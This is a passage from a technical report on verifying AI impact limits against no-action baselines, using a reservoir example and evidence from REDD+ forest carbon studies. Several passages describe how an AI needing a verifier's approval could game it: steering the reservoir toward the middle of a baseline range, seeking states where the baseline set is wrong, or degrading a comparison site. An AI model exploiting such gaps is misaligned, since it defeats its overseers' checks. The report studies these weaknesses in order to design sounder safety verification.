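Suppose the vase breaks on 10% of the recorded days when the agent stands still and on 10% of those when it walks about. One explanation is that walking has no effect, and the vase breaks on the same days either way. Another is that walking distracts the person on the days when they would have hit the vase, and startles them into hitting it on an equal number of other days. Nobody can observe the same day both ways, so recording more days would not show which explanation is right.

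*Counterfactual World Models* uses a number U drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In both of its example worlds, one action leads to the outcome U. The alternative action leads to U in one world and 1 − U in the other. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, but if the observed outcome is 0.9, the alternative would have given 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove the same thing with a normally distributed U and the outcomes U and −U. Switching actions then has an effect of zero in one world and −2U in the other.

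This affects safety specifications like the example in *Safeguarded AI*, which limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. If each person has a 10% chance of being harmed both with and without the AI, the probability being limited could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is 0 if the same people are harmed in both cases, and 10% if no one is harmed in both. Simulating the two cases with independent random numbers would give 9%, but that precise figure comes only from the choice to draw the numbers separately.

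A related weakness of a shared seed is that the measured impact can depend on details of the world model that no records can test. Suppose a model draws a number between 0 and 1 each day, and the vase breaks if the number is below 0.1 while the agent stands still. When the agent walks about, the vase breaks below 0.1 in one version of the model and above 0.9 in a second version. Both versions predict breakages on 10% of days and fit any set of records equally well. But with a shared seed, walking has an average impact of 0 in the first version and 0.2 in the second.

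*Counterfactual World Models* proves this for any model that turns random numbers into outcomes by a reversible rule. Relabelling the random numbers separately for each action, without changing their distribution, leaves every prediction the same but can change the answers about individual events. Kim and colleagues' dinosaur model reused its random input in this way and gave good results, but its training did not guarantee them.

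Using the same random numbers in both runs is easier to justify with a hand-written model, provided the numbers stand for identifiable things. If a number represents the rain on day six, an engineer can argue that opening a gate doesn't change the rain, so the same number belongs in both runs. People can examine that assumption about the world. The random inputs of a learned model usually don't represent anything identifiable.

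Yang and colleagues try to impose the right matching during training. Their model infers the hidden situation from an observed outcome, predicts the outcome of another action, then works backwards from that prediction to check that it recovers the original outcome. This check can detect a model whose inferred situation depends on which action the robot took. But it can't resolve their own counterexample, the world with outcomes U and −U, because a model that leaves U alone and a model that flips the sign and then flips it back both pass.

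The paper also describes a planner that keeps its current plan if the new one is too likely to turn out worse in the same situation. This resembles a harm limit with the current plan as the baseline. The paper outlines experiments for all of this but reports no results.

### Correcting the observed outcome

The correction introduced earlier for the reservoir shifts the observed outcome by the model's predicted difference between two actions. It avoids the problem by assuming that the effect of chance and the effect of the action add together.

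Both November papers show that, with perfect average predictions, the correction's mean squared error equals the variance of the individual effect, which measures how much the effect of switching actions varies from one occasion to another. *Counterfactual World Models* turns this into an interaction ratio:

variance of the effect of switching actions / variance of the outcome under the alternative action

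When the ratio is 0, the correction is exact. The correction is better than predicting the average outcome when the ratio is below 1, and worse when it is above 1. For the outcomes U and 1 − U, the ratio is 4. The average effect of switching between them is zero, so the correction leaves an observed 0.9 unchanged when the right answer is 0.1.

To test the ratio, the researchers gradually changed a fault in a simulated robot hand from one that adds a constant error to each command into one that scales the command. The theoretical ratios were 0 for a purely additive fault, 0.5 halfway and 2 for a purely scaling fault. The measured ratios were 0.50 halfway and 2.01 at the end. At the halfway point, a learned model with the correction still explained about 70.5% of the variation in the true outcomes, compared with 52.9% for a perfect simulator without the observed outcome.

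Two further checks show that the benefit depends on both the outcome of the particular event and the predicted effect of the action. With outcomes swapped in from other occasions, the corrected model explained between −14.6% and 6.3% of the variation, where a negative value means it did worse than always predicting the average. Copying the observed outcome unchanged explained 6.7–43.5%.

In a planning test, the model had to find the command that would have reached a goal in an event that had just happened. The researchers then replayed the event with the same hidden disturbance. The corrected model's choice reached the goal in 35–69% of cases, compared with 9–25% for the same model without the correction. A planner with a perfect simulator reached it in 14–23% of cases when it wasn't given the disturbance, and in every case when it was.

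The correction was less useful for later steps. When the same fault lasted for all three moves, the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance arrived at each step, success changed by between −4 and 6 points. An observed outcome therefore gives information only about the disturbance at that step. To estimate the no-action world over a longer period, a verifier needs either a lasting disturbance or new observations.

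The accuracy of the correction also depends on which variables are corrected. For a boat in a steady current, correcting its position is almost exact. Correcting the camera image pixel by pixel leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat, and a position read from that image has nearly six times the squared error of a prediction that ignores the observed outcome. A formal model with variables such as water level therefore has an advantage over one that predicts video.

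The predicted difference must also reflect what the action causes. The paper assumes that past actions depended only on what the model can observe, plus independent randomness, and that the records include the actions in question. The first condition holds for an autopilot that steers from the same camera as the model, but not for a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. At the reservoir, the former keeper may have released more water whenever storm clouds gathered. If the model doesn't include clouds, the records will show large releases alongside rising water, and the model may predict that releases hardly lower the level.

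Records can reveal some violations of the additive assumption. If outcomes are more spread out under one action than another, the hidden influence probably scales the action. But equal spreads don't show that the assumption holds, since U and 1 − U have the same spread and still give a ratio of 4. Showing that the ratio is small requires knowing where the disturbance enters, or having a trustworthy simulator or repeated trials with the same disturbance.

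The ratio also helps determine when to stop trying to match individual histories. In a chaotic world, the outcomes with and without the action eventually become unrelated. If their variances are equal, the ratio is then 2, so a corrected baseline has twice the squared error of the plain average. Rain adds the same depth to the reservoir whether the AI released 1 cm or 2 cm that day, so a verifier can hope to estimate the level after a particular wet week. It can't do this for the weather a year later, so it can only compare the odds of different weather with and without the action.

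## How can a verifier allow for baseline error, and how can the baseline be tested?

A verifier can work with a set of possible no-action worlds instead of one exact baseline, as long as the set contains the true one. Suppose engineers have found the reservoir's tributary but can only show that it adds between 0 and 3 cm a day. After ten days with the gates shut, the level would be between 500 and 530 cm. The verifier has only this range, which contains the true level of 520 cm.

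### Three verdicts

Let B be the set of possible baselines and K the limit on deviation. The true baseline b belongs to B, so the true deviation lies between the smallest and the largest deviation from any member of the set:

min over b′ in B of d(s, b′) ≤ d(s, b) ≤ max over b′ in B of d(s, b′)

The verifier can therefore return one of three verdicts:

- Accept, if the largest deviation is at most K. The true deviation is then within the limit.
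- Reject, if the smallest deviation is above K. The true deviation then exceeds the limit.
- Undecided, in every other case, because the answer may depend on which baseline is the true one.

A verifier with a single forecast b̂ and a bound E on the baseline error can treat every state within E of b̂ as a possible baseline. By the triangle inequality, it can accept if d(s, b̂) + E ≤ K and reject if d(s, b̂) − E > K. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this, since the verifier can use a set of world models instead of one.

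The next table applies the three verdicts to the level observed on the tenth day, with a limit of 15 cm.

| Daily release | Level on day 10 | True impact | Smallest deviation | Largest deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 520 cm | 0 | 0 | 20 | undecided |
| 0.5 cm | 515 cm | 5 | 0 | 15 | accept |
| 1 cm | 510 cm | 10 | 0 | 20 | undecided |
| 2 cm | 500 cm | 20 | 0 | 30 | undecided |
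| 4 cm | 480 cm | 40 | 20 | 50 | reject |

The verifier makes no false statement, but it cannot certify an AI that does nothing. It does certify one that releases half a centimetre a day, because that AI ends at 515 cm, the middle of the range, where the largest deviation is smallest. An AI that needs the verifier's approval would therefore have a reason to steer the reservoir towards the middle of the range. This time the width of the set causes the interference, even though the set contains the truth.

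### Submitting the no-op

A designer can discover this problem in advance by submitting the no-op to the verifier as if it were the AI's policy. With the inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing has no impact, so the verifier should accept it. If the verifier does not accept it, either the set is too wide for the limit or the true baseline is missing from the set. At the reservoir, the largest deviation after no action is 20 cm, so a limit of 15 cm fails the check.

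The check matters because operators usually fall back on inaction when the verifier rejects a plan. If the verifier cannot certify inaction either, operators have no approved option.

To solve the problem by raising the limit to 20 cm, a designer would have to know that the level will reach 520 cm. Before the trial, the level after inaction could be anywhere from 500 to 530 cm. If the verifier treats the final level and the baseline as separate unknowns, it has to allow for an AI that does nothing and ends at 530 cm while the baseline is 500 cm. The limit then has to be 30 cm to certify doing nothing, and 40 cm to certify a release of 1 cm a day, which lowers the reservoir by only 10 cm. The other 30 cm covers what the engineers don't know about the tributary.

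Better information helps more than a higher limit. If a gauge narrows the estimated inflow to between 1.5 and 2.5 cm a day, the baseline set shrinks to between 515 and 525 cm. The largest deviation after no action is then 5 cm, so the 15 cm limit passes the check.

The stepwise baseline also gives a narrower set. The set covers a single day, so it stays 3 cm wide however long the trial lasts. After a day of inaction the level has risen by 2 cm and the largest deviation from the set is 2 cm, so a daily limit of 2 cm certifies doing nothing. But it also certifies releasing 1 cm every day, which adds up to 100 cm after 100 days.

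### Running each possible world twice

A simulated comparison avoids the problem by using the same unknown inflow on both sides. The verifier takes each model m in its set M, runs it once with the agent's policy π and once with no-ops, and looks for the largest difference:

max over m in M of d(sₘ(π), sₘ(no-op))

The tributary's inflow cancels, as before, so releases of r cm a day give a difference of 10r cm in every model. With a limit of 15 cm, the verifier accepts releases only up to 1.5 cm a day. An AI that does nothing always has a deviation of zero.

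Any model, however bad, would give zero because the two runs are identical, so passing the no-op check this way is no evidence that the model is right. The check cannot reveal the missing pump, which draws another 0.5 cm for every centimetre released. With the pump running, a release of 1.5 cm a day lowers the reservoir by 22.5 cm, but the verifier would accept it under a limit of 15 cm because the model omits the pump.

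The proof must therefore also include a bound ρ(π) on how much the responses missing from the model could add to the agent's impact. The verifier accepts only if the largest simulated difference plus ρ(π) is at most K. Suppose engineers can show that opening the gates never removes more than 1 extra centimetre for each centimetre released. The true impact then lies between 10r and 20r cm. The verifier accepts releases of up to 0.75 cm a day, rejects those above 1.5 cm and leaves the rest undecided.

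Doing nothing triggers no responses, so ρ is zero for the no-op and the check still passes. For the same reason, watching the reservoir with the gates shut cannot test ρ. Someone has to open the gates and compare the fall in the water level with the model's prediction, and the result will be clear only if the rest of the forecast is precise. If an AI releases 2 cm a day and the inflow is between 0 and 3 cm a day, the reservoir should end between 480 and 510 cm. With the pump, it ends at 490 cm, which is within that range. The gauge narrows the predicted range to 495–505 cm, so a level of 490 cm shows that something is missing from the model.

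### What an accepted proof covers

When the verifier accepts a measured comparison, the modelled variables are guaranteed to differ from the true no-action state by at most K, provided the baseline set contains that state. When it accepts a simulated comparison, the same guarantee holds if M contains a model that is right about everything except the omitted responses, and if ρ bounds those responses.

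Engineers may only be able to say that the set has a 99% chance of containing the true baseline. The limit can then fail in at most 1% of cases. With the inaction baseline, the agent can't raise that figure, because its actions don't affect what would have happened without it, but it could still do all its damage in those cases. The stepwise baseline is less secure, because the agent's actions determine the state each forecast starts from. An agent that optimises against the limit may seek out states where the set is wrong, so the 99% has to hold in every state it can reach, not just on average.

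The guarantee doesn't cover variables outside the model or any other definition of doing nothing, and it doesn't show that a 15 cm change is harmless.

### Where the error bound comes from

A range such as 0 to 3 cm a day needs evidence, but nobody can observe the no-action world once the agent has acted. The available tests use observations of inaction at some other time or place, and each needs an assumption to justify applying the result to the agent's situation.

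| Test | What it involves at the reservoir | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Idle periods | forecasting past periods when the gates were shut | the inflow then was like the inflow during the deployment |
| Logged no-ops | forecasting the next day's level whenever the AI leaves the gates shut | the AI's reasons for choosing those days have nothing to do with the inflow |
| Comparable site | watching a similar reservoir that has no AI | without the AI, both would be at the same level |
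| Difference-in-differences | adding the other reservoir's rise since deployment to this one's starting level | without the AI, both would have risen by the same amount |
| Synthetic control | averaging several reservoirs, with weights that reproduce this one's past | the weights would still fit if the AI had done nothing |

Suppose a neighbouring reservoir, also with its gates shut, rises from 300 to 318 cm during the trial. Its level can't be compared directly, because it started 200 cm lower. Difference-in-differences uses its 18 cm rise instead and estimates a no-action level of 518 cm, 2 cm too low. If two other reservoirs rise 1 cm and 3 cm a day, a synthetic control that weights them equally rises 2 cm a day and gives the correct level of 520 cm. A local storm could make either estimate wrong.

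Idle periods can test the baseline only if they match the chosen meaning of doing nothing. Records from the years when the keeper released 1.5 cm a day cannot directly test a forecast in which the gates stay shut. Also, if the AI shuts the gates mainly in dry weather, the logged no-ops will have unusually low inflows, and a range fitted to them will be too low for wet weeks. The designer can avoid this by choosing the no-op days at random, though the farmers will then go without water on some days.

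#### How many tests a record provides

A year of idle records provides 365 tests of a one-day forecast, 36 separate tests of a ten-day forecast and only 3 tests of a hundred-day forecast. If the true level falls inside the predicted range in all n tests, and the tests are independent, the chance of failure on the next one is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. This comes to 0.8% for the one-day forecast, 8% for the ten-day forecast and 63% for the hundred-day forecast. The real figures would be worse, because neighbouring days share the same weather.

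Over ten days, the one-day tests give no stronger a guarantee than the direct test. If each day's range has a 0.8% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails can be as high as 8%. But the one-day tests match what the stepwise baseline needs, and they can continue after deployment. An AI that leaves the gates shut on a random 1 day in 20 adds about 18 one-day tests a year, but it will almost never leave them shut for ten days in a row. Testing the inaction baseline during operation would therefore require a deliberate ten-day shutdown, which would start from a reservoir the AI had already changed.

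### Evidence from forest carbon credits

Forest conservation provides a rare test of no-action forecasts over several years. Under the REDD+ scheme (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project protects an area of tropical forest and sells carbon credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. The number of credits depends on the gap between the deforestation observed in the area and the amount forecast without the project. In this report's terms, the scheme compares a measured outcome with a simulated inaction baseline.

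Developers usually made these forecasts by extending past deforestation rates and kept them fixed for up to ten years. Although the projects involve no AI agent, the developer gains from a baseline that overestimates deforestation, because a higher forecast lets the project sell more credits.

#### Forecasts against synthetic controls

West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, examined 12 projects. They built a synthetic control for each from rural properties with similar access, terrain and deforestation history, then measured deforestation on those properties while the project ran. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls. They also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to places without a project to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Only one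 project's effect stood out from the placebo results.

The main fault in the forecasts, which resembles the missing tributary, was that most of them assumed earlier deforestation rates would continue. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012, after the government acted against it, so the fall looked like the projects' achievement. The one forecast that was lower than its synthetic control came from a model of local land use, built with local participation.

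A larger study by West, Wunder and colleagues, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), covered 27 projects with 31 separate sites in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. The researchers dropped five sites because the controls were a poor match, and found evidence of reduced deforestation at six of the remaining 26. The developers' forecasts, available for 18 of the projects, implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the synthetic controls as the baseline, about 5.5 million of those credits (6.2%) represented real reductions. The final version in *Science* gave 6.1%, according to *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (Mongabay, 2023).

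West and colleagues suggest that some developers forecast badly in good faith, that others were stuck with baselines set years earlier, and that some may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. The rules left room for such inflation. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, applied four officially approved forecasting methods to the same four projects. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest.

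#### The critics' reply

Verra, the organisation that certified the projects, objected that it issues credits for the reductions a project delivers, not for those its developers predicted. This is fair about the 89 million, which is a forecast and not a count of credits sold. But a delivered reduction is still the difference between observed deforestation and a forecast of deforestation under no action, so it still depends on the baseline.

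Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for the company Space Intelligence, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. Their objections still deserve attention because each identifies a way a synthetic control can fail.

One objection concerns measurement. Suppose satellites detect a share R_d of the real clearings and wrongly mark a share R_f of the standing forest as cleared. If both shares are the same in the project and its control, then

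measured difference = (R_d − R_f) · true difference

This error shrinks the measured difference between the two sites, so it doesn't cancel as an error that added the same area to both would. In wet tropical forest, where R_d is 0.83 and R_f is 0.002, the data understate a project's effect by 17%. In the drier parts of Africa, where R_d is 0.19 and R_f is 0.08, they understate it by 89%.

The critics also found poor matches. The controls for one project in dense Congolese rainforest came from four places, three of them in savanna woodland and the fourth more than 600 km away. The whole project area was under a logging concession, but none of the control land was. The matching also ignored distance to roads, which an earlier review had identified as the most important driver of deforestation.

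Mitchard and colleagues' objection to the validation test is the most useful one for a verifier. West and colleagues had accepted a control if, in a period before the project began, the final gap between control and site was below 0.5% of the project's area. But ten of the sites had lost less than 0.5% of their forest before the project, so a control could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Mitchard and colleagues instead required the largest gap to stay below 20% of the site's own deforestation, and the error in the validation period to be less than five times the error in the period used for fitting. Only 6 of 30 sites passed both tests. The results were also sensitive to the matching method. Removing one filter reversed the finding at seven sites, and one Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

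Finally, the critics found two calculation errors, and correcting them raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Also applying the 17% satellite correction would raise it to about 12%. The correction for dry African forest would be far larger, and poor matching could have shifted individual results in either direction. The reply therefore casts serious doubt on the estimates for individual projects, but it doesn't show that the developers' forecasts were accurate.

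#### Later estimates

A 2025 study in *Science* by a different group used synthetic controls for 52 projects in 14 countries. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre with a co-author on the study, 32% of the project units had significantly less deforestation than their controls, and real reductions backed about 13.2% of the tradable credits.

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but that the 44 together had claimed 10.7 times the reduction the evaluations supported. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, this ratio falls to about 4.

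They also tested the objection about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a public satellite dataset recorded a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the projects' own data, so the public data did not miss clearings that the developers had seen. This answers the general objection but not the specific one from Mitchard and colleagues, who had criticised a different dataset. The comparison also covered only the project areas, because developers hadn't reported the rates in the areas they based their forecasts on.

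Swinfield and colleagues could trace the sources of the excess for 17 projects. Developers had based their forecasts on reference areas that were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. The choice of these areas accounted for roughly 57% of the excess and the forecasting method for roughly 78%. The two add up to more than 100% because the developers' satellite data reduced the excess. These shares are very uncertain, but the developers had controlled both the choice of reference areas and the forecasting method.

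An omitted variable could still bias the independent estimates. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a variable would have to be. The strongest influence they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. In their sample, 23 projects had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. An unknown influence as strong as travel time could bring the estimates up to the claims for 10 of the 23, including five where the estimates already supported the claims. One three times as strong could do so for 17, leaving six claims still too high. A verifier could choose the width of a set of baselines in the same way, by stating how strong an omitted influence it allows for, relative to the strongest one it has measured.

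#### Forecasts where nothing happened

None of these studies observed the true baseline, because all the projects went ahead. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) observed it in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*. They chose 27 forest areas that resembled REDD+ sites but had no project, and treated each as if a project had begun there in 2011. The deforestation that followed was the no-action outcome, so they could carry out the no-op check on real land by comparing every estimate with what happened.

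| Estimate of deforestation in 2011–2021 | Average error, in percentage points a year | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|
| The area's own rate in the previous decade | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| The rate in the surrounding region in the previous decade | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Past rates at places that had resembled the area ten years earlier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| The rate at matched places in 2011–2021 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

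A goodness of fit of 1 means the estimates match the true rates exactly. Estimates from the area's own past did quite well for the first year, with a fit of about 0.7, but this fell to 0.13 over the full decade. Estimates from the regional rate started badly and improved with time. Matched places gave the best estimates over every period, without any simulation. Several of the researchers are connected to a charity that develops the matching method, and they describe the result as support for the method rather than proof.

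All three forecasts predicted too little deforestation on average, while the forecasts that developers used to sell credits predicted too much. The areas and periods differ, so the comparison only suggests that the developers' errors followed their incentives. If so, a system that benefits from an error in the baseline should have no part in choosing the model or the comparison sites.

A verifier learns the no-action outcome from comparison sites only afterwards, so it can't use them to certify a plan in advance, however good their record. Their past errors can still help it decide how wide the next baseline set should be. West and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately degrade a control area to make a project look better. An AI that could influence the neighbouring reservoir could do the same. They also warn that a long project may outlast its controls. If AI systems came to run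 every reservoir in the region, no untouched one would be left for comparison.

### Writing the baseline down

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecasts a no-action world whenever it estimates the costs and benefits of a regulation, and a verifier can use advice from its 2010 guidelines for economic analyses. The guidelines define the baseline as the best assessment of the world without the regulation, and note that conditions will change even without it. Under the guidelines, analysts should state every assumption clearly enough for others to reproduce the baseline, list what is uncertain, and put most of their effort into the parts that affect the result most.

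They should also set the dates on which the comparison starts and ends. The comparison may need to start before a rule takes effect, because firms may react as soon as they expect it. Farmers below the dam might plant crops that need more water once they hear that an AI is coming, and the last idle months would then no longer show what happens without it. A later end date captures more delayed effects but relies on less reliable forecasts, so EPA asks analysts to balance the two.

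EPA usually prefers a single baseline. Where no single description of the no-action world is reasonable, it allows a probability distribution or several baselines, but only as many as are needed to cover the main uncertainties. A few scenarios may be enough to inform a decision, but a proof has to hold for every baseline in the set. For the reservoir's level, checking 500 and 530 cm is sufficient, because the largest deviation always occurs at one end of the range. Checking only the ends can fail if something changes abruptly between them, such as water reaching a turbine's intake.

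The guidelines also require each comparison to use the same assumptions on both sides. A verifier breaks this rule when it treats the final level and the baseline as separate unknowns.
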